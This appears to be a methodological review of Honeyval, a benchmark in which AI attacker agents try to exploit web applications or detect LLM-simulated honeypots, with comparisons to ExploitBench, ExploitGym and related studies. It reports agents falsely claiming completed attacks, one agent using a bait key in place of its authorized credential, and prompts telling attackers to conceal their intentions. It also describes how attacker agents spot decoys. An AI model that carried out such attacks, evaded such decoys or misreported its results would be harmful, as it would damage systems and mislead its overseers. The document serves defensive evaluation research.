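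Very low accuracy probably does matter. Gemini CLI reported the Trapster decoy that receives only the path in 99% of runs. The five models in the main comparison all pass the functional tests for more than 70% of applications, and the differences in their pass rates may be too small to have a visible effect when so much else varies between the models (own reasoning).

The missing correlation is puzzling because agents often cited inconsistent responses when they reported a honeypot. Several explanations could reconcile the two findings (own reasoning). The agent may never send the requests that the honeypot gets wrong. It may also mistake a wrong response for an ordinary bug, which an agent looking for flaws has good reason to investigate rather than leave. And attacks may provoke contradictions that harmless tests do not, in which case the pass rate would miss the inconsistencies that agents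 notice.

Agents also repeatedly cited slow responses and timeouts. Vero and colleagues found no clear correlation between response time and detection either, but their averages are consistent with one. Agents reported the two slowest honeypots, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 9B, in 30% and 33% of runs, compared with 16% to 21% for the other three. Three of the four agents, taken separately, also reported these two most often (own arithmetic).

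Five models are too few to draw a firm conclusion, and DiffusionGemma doesn't fit the pattern. Gemini CLI reported it in 50% of runs, compared with 38% for the slower Gemini 3 Flash. DiffusionGemma also has a lower pass rate, so this comparison can't separate the effect of speed from that of accuracy. A better test would artificially delay the fastest honeypot's responses without changing their content (own reasoning).

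### Harmless requests and attacks

A high pass rate shows that a honeypot can serve an honest client. Attackers send different kinds of requests, and for many of these the specification does not define how a real vulnerable server would respond.

The vulnerable calculator in BAXBENCH, for example, may run an attacker's command where the specification requires an error. A honeypot that always follows the specification will look secure, which may be realistic but gives the attacker a reason to stop. One that simulates the vulnerability has to invent the result of a command that never ran and keep later responses consistent with it. The functional tests can't show which of these a honeypot will do, or how well (own reasoning).

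The tests also miss effects outside the response, such as the absence of network traffic when a honeypot reports a download that never happened.

Attacks are also much longer than the functional tests. An average run in the main task has 78.5 requests, while a test that creates, reads and deletes one item needs only a few. If models simulate the service less consistently as the history grows, short tests will overstate how consistent the honeypot is late in an attack. An evaluator could check this by repeating the same harmless tests after a long recorded exchange and comparing the pass rate with the original one (own reasoning).

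Low scores are therefore easier to interpret than high ones. A honeypot that fails many harmless tests has a fault that could affect the main task, whatever the attacker does, but one that passes nearly all of them may still respond badly to an attack. Vero and colleagues also found that the pass rate can fall sharply when a developer gives the honeypot extra instructions, so a score applies only to the configuration that produced it.

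### Errors in the tests

A test suite can itself be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair faults in real programs, uses tests to decide whether a repair works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The share for the whole benchmark is probably lower, since faulty tests are more likely among such problems (own reasoning).

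The same kind of error in Honeyval would make an accurate honeypot look inaccurate. Suppose a specification requires only an error for invalid input, but the test requires a particular error code. A honeypot that returned another reasonable code would fail, and so would every other application run with the same choice.

An evaluator can guard against this by running the suite on a real implementation that is known to be correct. If the implementation fails, either the test is wrong or the implementation isn't correct, and the evaluator has to find out which before relying on the honeypot's score. Vero and colleagues did this for BAXBENCH with the solutions that people had reviewed. For Honeyval, they describe both real versions of each application as correct but do not report running the tests on them. They made small changes to some applications, so the check would be worth repeating.

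The check can miss an error if the same person wrote the test and the implementation, because both may contain the same unstated assumption. An implementation that someone else wrote from the specification alone is better evidence. Honeyval's results provide something similar. Gemini 3 Flash, working from the specification, failed in only two of 80 application runs, so it passed each application's suite in at least three of its five attempts. It is therefore unlikely that any suite requires a response that nobody could work out from the specification (own reasoning).

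One weakness in this argument is that BAXBENCH has been public since 2025, so a model may have been trained on its tests. The model could then produce an expected response that the specification does not give. *AUTOBAXBUILDER* cites such contamination as a reason to keep updating benchmarks. Testing models on newly written applications would show whether they still pass at similar rates.

Tests can also be too lenient. A correct implementation can't reveal this, because it passes strict and lenient tests alike, so an evaluator needs a version that is known to be wrong. For example, a version of the stock service that ignores deletions should fail at step 4. If it passes, the suite does not test deletion properly. Trapster's rule-based decoy scored 6% with no variation between repetitions, so it passed for one of the 16 applications every time (own arithmetic). That application's tests are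 worth checking because they may be too easy, although the application may simply need no memory.

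## Insecure implementations: can the attacker exploit a real flaw?

Vero and colleagues also run each agent against the insecure implementation of every application, because neither the functional tests nor the main task can reveal an incompetent attacker. The prompt and goal are the same as in the main task, so the prompt doesn't reveal which kind of target the agent faces. Repeated failure here points to a lack of skill or to the limits on the runs.

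### A precedent in adversarial machine learning

Researchers who attack image classifiers met the same problem years earlier. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that has been changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a neural network give a different answer. Researchers usually evaluate a defence by attacking it and reporting how rarely the attack succeeds. A low success rate can mean that the network is robust, or that the attack is too weak to find adversarial examples that exist.

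Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a test for weak attacks. They alter the defended network so that an adversarial example must exist, then run the original attack on the altered version. For an image *x* and a largest permitted change *ε*, the test has four steps:

1. Generate some images very close to *x* and others at exactly distance *ε* from it.
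2. Keep every layer of the network except the last, and train a new last layer to separate the close images from the distant ones.
3. Skip the image if the new layer makes any mistakes. If it makes none, every distant image is within the attack's reach and gets a different label from *x*, so it is an adversarial example by construction.
4. Run the original attack and record whether it finds an adversarial example.

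The test score is the share of images for which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues also measure how difficult the test is by trying random changes, with about as many attempts as the attack makes.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published, peer-reviewed defences, and the original evaluations of 11 failed. A failed test does not prove that a defence is useless, but stronger attacks broke all 11. Nine had already been broken, and they broke the other two. They hoped that such tests would become a major part of future evaluations. Vero and colleagues do not cite the paper, although their insecure implementations serve much the same purpose.

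Zimmermann and colleagues altered the defence itself, so the attack still faced most of the original obstacles. Honeyval instead replaces the honeypot with a real application that matches it in specification and goal but not in speed. Claude Code sent the Claude Haiku 4.5 honeypot an average of 78.2 requests. At the median response time of 13.7 seconds, sending them one at a time would mean about 18 minutes of waiting out of the agent's one-hour limit (own arithmetic). An agent could therefore succeed on the fast real application but run short of time on the slow honeypot. Adding the same delay to the real application would make the control a closer match (own reasoning).

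### Checking the outcome with a program

An agent's own report is a poor measure of success. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against a real machine with three deliberately vulnerable services. In 73 of the 400 runs (own arithmetic), the model declared the attack complete before it had exploited all three services, and in one of those runs it had exploited none.

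In Honeyval, the prompt names the exact table, administrator password, file name or the address that should receive the browser data, so the program that checks for success can look for a specific result. For example, changing the password to some other value would not meet the goal (own reasoning).

As Vero and colleagues describe it, the check tests whether the agent succeeds, not how. An agent might succeed through a flaw that the programmer introduced by accident. That would still be evidence of skill, which this control is meant to provide, but it would not show that the agent can find the intended flaw (own reasoning).

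### Success with three prompts

Vero and colleagues tested three versions of the agent's prompt. The first only asks the agent to exploit the application. The second, which they used in the main experiments, adds that the application may be a honeypot and tells the agent to report it and stop if so. The third also tells the agent to conceal its intentions.

Each addition could lower the success rate. An agent that expects honeypots may mistake a real application for one and leave before exploiting it, and an agent that has to hide may avoid attacks that would have worked. The table gives exploit success rates on the insecure implementations, with standard deviations over the five repetitions.

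| Attacker agent | Exploit only | Also detect honeypots | Also hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Gemini 3 Flash | 60.0% ± 9.5 | 58.8% ± 3.4 | 52.5% ± 7.1 |
| ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.0% ± 12.0 | 68.8% ± 8.8 | 70.0% ± 10.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 91.2% ± 5.6 | 88.8% ± 8.1 | 86.2% ± 8.1 |
| Claude Code | 92.5% ± 5.2 | 98.8% ± 2.8 | 90.0% ± 5.6 |

Vero and colleagues see no trend across the three prompts that holds for all four agents. The totals support this, with the agents succeeding in 239, 252 and 239 of 320 runs (own arithmetic). Individual agents vary more. The ReAct agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 15 points between the first prompt and the third, while Claude Code lost almost nine between the second and the third. Some of this variation is chance, but an evaluator who rewrites an agent's prompt can't assume that the agent's skill is unchanged.

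The program around the model makes a larger difference. With the second prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 24 more of 80 runs in Claude Code than as a ReAct agent, and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 24 more in Gemini CLI (own arithmetic). Their different run limits may explain part of this, since the ReAct agent has to stop after 50 steps and the coding agents after an hour.

Claude Code failed in only one of 80 runs, so it exploited every application in at least four of five attempts (own arithmetic). All 16 goals are therefore achievable, and the lack of an exploitable flaw cannot explain the other agents' failures.

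Vero and colleagues conclude from these rates that their agents represent capable attackers. The evidence is good for the two coding agents but weaker for the ReAct agent on Gemini 3 Flash, which failed in about four out of ten runs against small applications with real flaws.

### Less information about the API

The cost experiment, which varied how much of the specification Gemini CLI received, also included the insecure implementations. The agent succeeded in 85% of runs with no information about the API, 89% with only the endpoint names and 86% with the full specification. If each figure comes from 80 runs, the highest and lowest differ by three successes (own arithmetic). Gemini CLI scored 88.8% with the full specification in the main experiments, so a similar gap can appear even when the agent receives the same information.

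The agent may have managed without the specification because the applications are small and their endpoints are easy to find. An agent told to delete a named table also knows from its instructions that there is a database and what the table is called (own reasoning). The result might not hold for a large application or a vaguer goal.

### How precise the success rates are

The 58.8% for the ReAct agent on Gemini 3 Flash corresponds to 47 successes in 80 runs. One common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which Erdem also uses. For *n* runs and an observed rate *p*, the 95% interval is

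(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

With *n* = 80 and *p* = 0.5875, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 47.8% to 68.9% (own arithmetic). The formula assumes 80 independent runs with the same chance of success, but Honeyval has five runs on each of 16 applications, and some applications are probably harder than others.

In an extreme case, an agent would always break nine of the applications and never break the other seven. Every repetition would give the same results, so more repetitions would not help predict how the agent would do on a seventeenth application.

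The published figures suggest that the Gemini 3 Flash agent is fairly close to this case. Its mean of 58.8% and standard deviation of 3.4 points are only possible if it had nine successes out of 16 in three repetitions and ten in the other two. If every run had the same chance of success, whatever the application, the standard deviation would be around 12.3 points (own arithmetic). A standard deviation from five repetitions is imprecise, but this agent's standard deviations with the other two prompts, 9.5 and 7.1 points, are also below what independent runs would give. Gemini CLI's standard deviation of 8.1 points is almost exactly what independent runs would give, so its failures may be more scattered.

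The interval above is probably too wide for the agent's success rate on these 16 applications, for which 80 runs are plenty, but it is too narrow for the agent's success rate on similar applications elsewhere. A standard correction treats the 80 runs as 80/(1 + 4*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between runs on the same application. A correlation of 0.5 leaves the equivalent of 27 runs and an interval from 40% to 75%. A correlation of 1 leaves 16 runs and an interval from 35% to 79% (own arithmetic).

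Even the widest of these intervals depends on the 16 applications being a random sample, but Vero and colleagues don't describe choosing them at random from the 28 in BAXBENCH. Adding applications would reduce this uncertainty more than adding repetitions. Comparisons between agents are more reliable, because every agent faces the same 16 applications and a hard one is likely to be hard for all (own reasoning).

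### Variation between runs

Erdem's study has the opposite design, with many runs on a single target. The three services were a practice web shop with a known flaw, a remote login with a weak password, and a file server that anyone could open. The table shows how many services each model exploited in its 100 runs.

| Model | None | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 0 | 7 | 85 |
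| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 6 | 2 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 6 | 38 | 56 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 14B | 21 | 18 | 36 | 25 |

These models are older than Honeyval's, so their success rates are of little use for judging current attackers. But the runs still show how much one model's results can vary on an unchanged target. Qwen exploited everything in a quarter of its runs and nothing in a fifth of them. GPT-4o-mini went through the stages of the attack in 98 different orders across 100 runs, so a reader would learn little about the other runs from one transcript.

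The ranking also depends on the definition of success. GPT-4o-mini comes third if success means exploiting all three services, but first if one is enough, because it exploited at least one every time (own arithmetic).

Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target. At a success rate near 50%, 30 runs give an interval of about 18 points on either side, compared with 10 points for 100 runs. Honeyval uses far fewer, with five runs per application. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 57% (own arithmetic), so Honeyval can measure an agent's average across applications but not its reliability on a single one, such as the shopping cart.

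Server errors can make a control fail, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4. An early draft of the study reported that the model refused to attack in 42% of its runs. Erdem checked the logs and found that every supposed refusal was an error message from Anthropic's overloaded servers. These errors affected 91 of 1,135 requests to the model and cut 39 runs short. In the 58 runs without these errors, the model exploited all three services every time (own arithmetic).

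An evaluator who saw only the 61% would have judged this attacker mediocre. The audit also found that Claude ran with a randomness setting of 1.0 while the other models ran at 0.3, because the program never sent the intended value. Logging the exact settings and the reason each run ended would catch both problems.

### The ceiling

Claude Code succeeded in 79 of 80 runs, with a Wilson interval of 93% to 99.8% (own arithmetic). A much stronger attacker would score in the same range, so the test is too easy to separate the best agents (a ceiling effect).

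This ceiling is partly harmless in a control task, because the evaluator wants to know whether the agent can break small web applications, and Claude Code clearly can. It becomes a problem when someone draws conclusions about stronger attackers or harder targets. It can also hide a loss of skill if a new prompt makes Claude Code worse at difficult attacks. The score might not change, because the 16 applications may all be too easy to reveal the loss (own reasoning).

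Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in Honeyval's Claude Code agent, does much worse on harder targets. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, with its normal protections switched on. Sonnet 4.6 did not achieve full code execution on any of them. It ran in a simpler program than Claude Code, so the target is not the only difference. Still, a score of 98.8% in Honeyval is not evidence that an agent can attack hardened software.

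Evaluators can raise the ceiling by making existing targets harder. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, with standard defences that an evaluator can turn on or off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased research model, exploited 157 flaws with the defences off. When the researchers repeated its successful tasks with the defences on, it exploited 45 (own arithmetic).

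Honeyval has no low-end baseline for the insecure implementations, and adding one would also help. Zimmermann and colleagues used a random attack for this purpose. Here, an ordinary vulnerability scanner without a language model could serve as the baseline. If the scanner reached most of the goals, a success rate of 98.8% would require much less skill than it seems to (own reasoning).

### Partial success

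An agent that fails to delete the shopping cart's database table may have been one step away, or may never have found the flaw. Honeyval's success rate counts both cases as failures. ExploitBench instead uses 16 graded steps, from running the flawed code to executing code of the attacker's choice. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each of six models, out of nine tested, took to selected steps in at least one of three runs.

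| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the engine | Gained control beyond its sandbox | Executed chosen code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

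On a pass-or-fail test of code execution, all eight publicly available models would have tied at zero. The graded scale separates Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often gained some control, from Claude Haiku 4.5, which rarely triggered the flaw. It solves the problem of a test that is too hard, but it would not separate two agents that both reach the top step (own reasoning). In Honeyval, a graded scale would be most useful for the two ReAct agents.

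Lee and Brumley check each step with a program. For example, to test whether an agent can read memory that should be out of reach, the program puts a random number there and checks whether the agent's code returns it. A step counts only if the code passes three rounds with fresh random values, so memorised answers and exploits that work only some of the time both fail. Lee and Brumley also had to block two ways of cheating the checking program that early prototypes allowed: reading the secret values from disk and faking a crash.

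Their best-of-three scoring is less suitable for a control task because it measures a model's best result, whereas each run against a honeypot is a single attempt. An agent with Honeyval's 58.8% success rate could score as high as 93% if it needed only one success in three attempts (own arithmetic). Where Mythos Preview executed chosen code, it typically did so in two of the three runs.

The surrounding program also affected results in ExploitBench, though less than the choice of model did. When run in OpenAI's Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the engine on 20 flaws instead of 13, and ran code of its choice on one.

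### Whether the agent used the intended flaw

ExploitGym also checks which flaw the agent exploited. Each target contains a secret value, called a flag, that the agent can obtain only by executing code with privileges it should not have. After the agent submits the correct flag, a second AI agent reads the record of the attack and judges whether the attack used the flaw named in the task. The attempt counts as a success only if the second agent judges that it did.

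The second check removes many results. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the intended flaw for only 157, and GPT-5.5 captured 210 but used it for 120. In most of the other cases, the agent had found a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. Sometimes it decided that the intended flaw was unusable and searched the program for another. ExploitGym regards this as an important sign of capability but counts only the intended flaw, so that agents can be compared on the same task.

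Lee and Brumley argue that AI judges are biased and inaccurate. Wang and colleagues tested their AI judges on 58 attacks that two human experts had labelled. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the experts on all 58, and the Claude Opus 4.6 judge agreed on 56. In both disagreements, the Claude judge accepted an attack that had used an unrelated flaw. The researchers normally use both judges and send disagreements to a person, but only the Claude judge assessed Mythos Preview. If it made errors at the same rate there, about five of the 157 successes would be wrong (own arithmetic), far fewer than the 69 it rejected.

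Honeyval has less need for such a judge, because any verified success shows that the agent can break a real application. The judge would be useful for finding out which kinds of flaw an agent can exploit, or whether it only repeated a published attack (own reasoning).

ExploitGym's difficulty, however, makes failures hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every task, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Across all their experiments, agents succeeded on 239 of the 898 tasks. For the other 659, a failure may be due to the agent, the time limit or a target that nobody could break (own arithmetic and reasoning). GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks, and Mythos Preview on 24%. Honeyval's small applications avoid this ambiguity, but an evaluator who replaces them with larger ones will need a demonstrated exploit for each.

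## Secure implementations: does the attacker give up, and does it mistake real services for decoys?

Vero and colleagues also run every agent against the secure implementation of each application, where the attack should fail. They expect a capable agent to realise this and give up rather than waste resources, and not to report a honeypot, because the application is real.

Without the prompt's permission to give up, a long run on a secure application might only mean that the agent was following instructions (own reasoning).

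### How a run can end

The same ending can be a good or a bad sign, depending on whether the application has a flaw. Vero and colleagues specify which ending they expect for each version of the application. The rest of the table is this report's own reasoning.

| How the run ends | On the insecure version | On the secure version |
|---|---|---|
| A program verifies that the agent reached its goal | The agent can exploit a real flaw | The application has a flaw after all, or the verifying program is wrong |
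| The agent gives up | Premature surrender: the agent missed a flaw | Correct surrender |
| The agent claims a success that the program does not confirm | The agent misread the result of its attack | The agent misread the result of its attack |
| The agent reports a honeypot | A false alarm that costs the attacker a vulnerable target | A false alarm, although the attacker loses nothing by leaving |
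| The run reaches a limit | The agent lacked skill or time | The agent did not recognise when to stop |

A model may also refuse to attack. Counting refusals as surrenders would make a cautious model look good at judging security. Vero and colleagues at first told the agents that the assessment was authorised and had an educational purpose. They later dropped this wording because it did not affect refusals.

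The surrender rate on secure versions is only useful alongside the rate on insecure ones. An agent that gave up after one request to any target would have a perfect record on the secure versions, and only its results on the insecure ones would show that it was useless. Baek, Noh and colleagues faced a similar problem in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, which tested whether agents mishandle confidential data in routine office tasks. An agent that fails before it reaches the sensitive step can look safe because it leaks nothing. They therefore leave a safety criterion out of the score if the agent never took the action that criterion depends on, and they track how often this happens.

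The same idea would work for surrenders (own reasoning). The logs from the insecure versions show which kinds of attack succeed there. An evaluator could count a surrender on the secure version as correct only if the agent had first tried one of those kinds of attack, since otherwise the surrender may have been a lucky guess.

The program that verifies the outcome also exposes false claims of success. Baek and colleagues found similar mismatches between what agents claimed and what they had done. A claim of success can also be true of a system other than the target. When Roh and colleagues used their defence against the attack framework ARTEX, ARTEX's exploit worked on the isolated copy and left the real application intact in about half of the runs.

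Vero and colleagues list exploit success, cost and the false alarm rate as the main measures for this control task. They do not report how often agents surrendered or falsely claimed success. The ReAct agent on Gemini 3 Flash failed in 33 of its 80 runs on insecure versions (own arithmetic), and those failures could be any mixture of the last four endings in the table. The mixture matters for improving the agent, because a higher step limit would help with runs that ended too early but not with an agent that gives up or reports a honeypot.

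### Run length on a secure application

The secure implementation is the most natural comparison for run length on a honeypot, because the agent cannot reach its goal on either target (own reasoning). The insecure version is less suitable because a successful attack ends the run, and so are the rule-based mocks, because agents usually recognise them and leave.

Vero and colleagues do not report run lengths on the secure versions, so the following figures for them are invented. Claude Code sent an average of 82.7 requests to the honeypot on Gemini 3 Flash. If it also sent about 80 to the secure versions, the honeypot would be keeping the attacker engaged about as long as a real service without a flaw. If it sent only 40, something in the honeypot's responses would be prolonging the attack, perhaps hints of a flaw that does not exist or contradictions that the agent tries to resolve. If it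 sent 150, the attacker would be giving up on the honeypot early, even though 82.7 requests looks good beside the 39.9 it sent to the mocks.

A fair comparison would need some care (own reasoning):

- The real application should respond as slowly as the honeypot, so that the time limit affects both equally.
- The evaluator should compare the two targets for each application separately before averaging, because some applications give an attacker more to try than others.
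- Runs that end in a honeypot report should also have their own average, since a short run of that kind has a different cause from an early surrender.

None of this requires a new kind of experiment, because Vero and colleagues already run their agents on the secure versions. If the logs record each request, the lengths can be found by counting the requests.

### Vulnerable programs and their patched versions

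A secure implementation is most useful as a control when the flaw is the only difference between it and the insecure one. If the two also differ in speed or error messages, those differences might change how an agent behaves.

When a developer fixes a flaw in real software, the last version before the patch and the first one after it form a close pair. Benchmarks that test security skill on real software, such as CyberGym (which Vero and colleagues cite for the abilities of recent agents), can use such pairs for scoring. A strict rule would count an attack only if it works on the vulnerable version and fails on the patched one. The table shows how an evaluator could interpret each combination of results (own reasoning).

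| Vulnerable version | Patched version | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack works | Attack fails | The attack uses the flaw that the patch removed |
| Attack works | Attack works | The attack uses another flaw, or the patch is incomplete |
| Attack fails | Attack fails | The agent has no working attack |
| Attack fails | Attack works | The patch introduced a flaw, or the attack works only some of the time |

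ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 real flaws, relies on a second AI agent to judge whether an attack used the intended flaw. Testing the attack on a version with that flaw patched could largely replace the judge. This test would still give some wrong results, because a patch can change the program in ways that break an attack on a different flaw.

To show whether it knows when to stop, an agent has to attack the patched version from the beginning. Replaying an earlier attack does not test this. Starting from the beginning creates two problems (own reasoning). First, a large program probably contains other flaws, so a long run may be justified and a success may be real. Second, the agent may recognise the version number and know from its training that the developer has fixed the flaw. It would then give up correctly without having tested anything. Small applications written for the evaluation,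 like those in Honeyval, largely avoid both problems.

### Honeypot reports and false alarms

Vero and colleagues calculate two rates from the agents' honeypot reports. The detection rate is the share of honeypot runs in which the agent reports a honeypot, and the false alarm rate is the share of runs on real applications in which it does. Both are necessary because an agent that always reported a honeypot would have a detection rate of 100% without being able to tell honeypots from real applications.

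The table gives the detection rates for Honeyval's main honeypot prompt, with the honeypot models in the columns. The averages are own arithmetic.

| Attacker agent | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen 3.5 9B | GPT 5.4 Nano | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 28% | 15% | 24% | 28% | 22% |
| ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 12% | 11% | 19% | 3% | 11% |
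| Gemini CLI | 38% | 53% | 50% | 60% | 44% | 49% |
| Claude Code | 4% | 26% | 6% | 31% | 9% | 15% |

Gemini CLI reported honeypots far more often than the other agents did, but it also mistook real applications for honeypots at a similarly high rate. Vero and colleagues consider its judgement unreliable, along with that of the ReAct agent that runs on the same model. Each honeypot's detection rate was still higher than the matching false alarm rate, so the reports do carry some information.

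Gemini 3 Flash reported honeypots more than twice as often in Gemini CLI as it did as a ReAct agent. Gemini CLI may have made it better at recognising decoys or just quicker to suspect them, and the detection rate alone is not enough to tell which (own reasoning).

### How much a honeypot report is worth

An attacker who receives a honeypot report wants to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on the two rates and on how common honeypots are among the targets. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *p* the share of targets that are honeypots, Bayes' rule gives

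probability that a reported target is a honeypot = *dp* ÷ (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Vero and colleagues varied how much Gemini CLI knew about the API and published how often it reported honeypots and real applications as honeypots. With the full specification, it reported 33% of the honeypots and 26% of the real applications. If half of all targets are honeypots, about 56% of its reports are correct, which is only slightly better than chance.

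Honeypots are probably rarer than that in most networks. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 targets and 100 are honeypots. The agent reports 33 of the honeypots and 234 of the 900 real services as honeypots, so only 33 of its 267 reports, or about 12%, are right. An attacker who trusted them would abandon 234 real services to avoid 33 decoys. When the agent reports nothing, the chance that the target is a honeypot falls only from 10% to about 9%. The calculations in this paragraph are this report's own.

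| What Gemini CLI knows about the API | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Reports that are right if half the targets are honeypots | Reports that are right if one target in ten is a honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | 28% | 55% | 12% |
| Endpoint names only | 45% | 32% | 58% | 14% |
| Full specification | 33% | 26% | 56% | 12% |

The last two columns are our own calculations. Vero and colleagues suggest that an agent given only the endpoint names identifies honeypots more reliably because it learns more about the application while exploring it. Its detection rate is 12 points higher than with the full specification, but its false alarm rate is also six points higher, so a honeypot report is only slightly more likely to be correct. Chance could also explain the difference. In the main experiments, the same agent with the full specification detected the same honeypot 38% of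 the time. Using that figure instead of 33%, its reports would be correct 59% of the time when half the targets are honeypots, which is more often than with only the endpoint names (our calculation).

### Which real applications cause the false alarms

The published figures suggest that most of Gemini CLI's false alarms came from the secure versions (this report's own inference). For 100 runs on insecure versions and 100 on secure ones, all with the full specification, a false alarm rate of 26% means 52 false alarms. The agent exploited the flaw in 86 of the insecure runs, so at most 14 of those runs could have been false alarms. At least 38 must then have come from the secure versions.

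The same calculation gives a minimum of 41% on secure versions when the agent knew nothing about the API and 53% when it knew only the endpoint names. At all three levels, the minimum is higher than the detection rate on the honeypots. Gemini CLI would therefore have reported a secure, real application as a honeypot at least as often as it reported a real honeypot, so its reports would be useless for finding honeypots among targets that resist its attacks.

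This conclusion assumes that the false alarm rate covers equal numbers of runs on the secure and insecure versions, and that no run counts as both a success and a false alarm. The rate probably does not cover the insecure versions alone, because 26% and 86% add up to more than 100%. The second assumption could be wrong, since an agent might delete the table and then report a honeypot because the attack had been suspiciously easy. Separate false alarm rates for the two versions would settle the matter.

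Another result suggests that false alarms may mostly occur when an agent is already stuck. Gemini CLI and the ReAct agent on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded almost as often on the insecure versions when they could report a honeypot as when they could not. If false alarms had often interrupted attacks that were about to work, removing the option to report should have helped these agents more.

The wording of the prompt could encourage this. An agent that has run out of ideas can leave by admitting defeat or by reporting a honeypot, and the prompt makes reporting a honeypot easier. The agent may admit defeat only if it is sure that the application is secure, but it should report a honeypot as soon as it believes it has found one. The prompt also warns that staying in a honeypot would reveal the agent's tactics, which gives it a reason to leave early.

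Some of the correct detections may have the same cause. An agent that reports a honeypot whenever it fails to break in will sometimes be right, without having noticed anything odd about the responses. An evaluator could test this by making the secure applications and the honeypots equally strict and checking whether the agent reports both as honeypots at similar rates.

### Recognising a decoy and acting on it

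Telling an attacker agent what to look for can help it detect far more honeypots. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models and programs behind AI attacks, cites a result for an agent called Rouxii. With specific clues in its prompt, Rouxii correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases, compared with 19% without them. The result does not include how often the same clues lead Rouxii to mistake a real machine for a honeypot. If that rate were 26%, as for Gemini CLI, and one in ten targets were a honeypot, only 29% of Rouxii's honeypot reports would be correct (own arithmetic).

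Even a reliable honeypot warning is useful only if the agent acts on it. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini a limited budget and 20 machines, of which 12 were genuinely vulnerable and eight were honeypots. Two separate tools looked for honeypots, so the results show how the agent responds to a warning, not how well the model recognises a honeypot by itself.

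One tool examines a machine from outside before the agent attacks it. It rejected four of the eight honeypots and none of the 12 real machines. This setting is cautious about rejecting machines, but 12 real machines are too few to show that false alarms are rare. The result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 24% (own arithmetic, using the Wilson interval).

The other tool works after the agent has broken in. It checks whether the machine behaves consistently and whether it can send data out. Xie and colleagues tested it on eight real machines and eight honeypots, and it classified all 16 correctly. However, they had configured the real machines to allow outbound traffic and the honeypots to block it. The tool might misclassify a real server behind a strict firewall as a honeypot (own reasoning).

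A third part of the system lowers a machine's priority as the agent spends more on it. Xie and colleagues removed each part in turn, with a budget of $5 per run.

| Version of the agent | Real machines confirmed | Money spent on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.66 | $0.18 |
| Without the check before the attack | 3.33 | $0.61 |
| Without the check after breaking in | 2.66 | $0.31 |
| Without the falling priority | 0.33 | $0 |

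The agent could break into at most four of the real machines, and the complete version came close to that number. Without the later check, the agent entered just as many honeypots, but it spent more money on them and confirmed one fewer real machine on average. A late warning is therefore still useful if the agent leaves when it gets one.

In the last row, the agent entered no honeypots because, as Xie and colleagues explain, it made too little progress through the pool before its money ran out. An evaluator who looked only at spending on honeypots would mistake this for perfect avoidance and choose the worst of the four versions.

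An agent can also avoid a decoy without recognising it. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) asked small open models to export records from a mock service. In two exploratory sessions, the service leaked a real key and contained decoys elsewhere. The agent found the key, exported the records in six requests and never touched a decoy. It may not have suspected anything, since it already had what it needed (own reasoning).

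Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a fake one that raised an alarm when used. A different model used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions. In the remaining session, the agent read the response containing the bait but sent a credential that the service did not recognise, which was probably a mistake rather than a sign of caution. In a later experiment with several agents, three used the fake key and lost access to the service, and some kept trying the same key minutes later.

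Legitimate software can also trigger the defender's alarm. In one of these experiments, Ghifiardi gave the correct key to an agent authorized to use the service, but the agent found the fake key, used it instead and lost its access. Because such false alarms can happen, Ghifiardi recommends temporary, reversible responses.

Honeyval counts an agent as having detected a honeypot only when the agent reports one. An agent that voices suspicion in its reasoning but carries on counts as deceived, so the detection rate may understate how often agents suspect a honeypot. Searching the logs for unreported suspicions would show by how much (own reasoning).

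### A real system taken for a simulation

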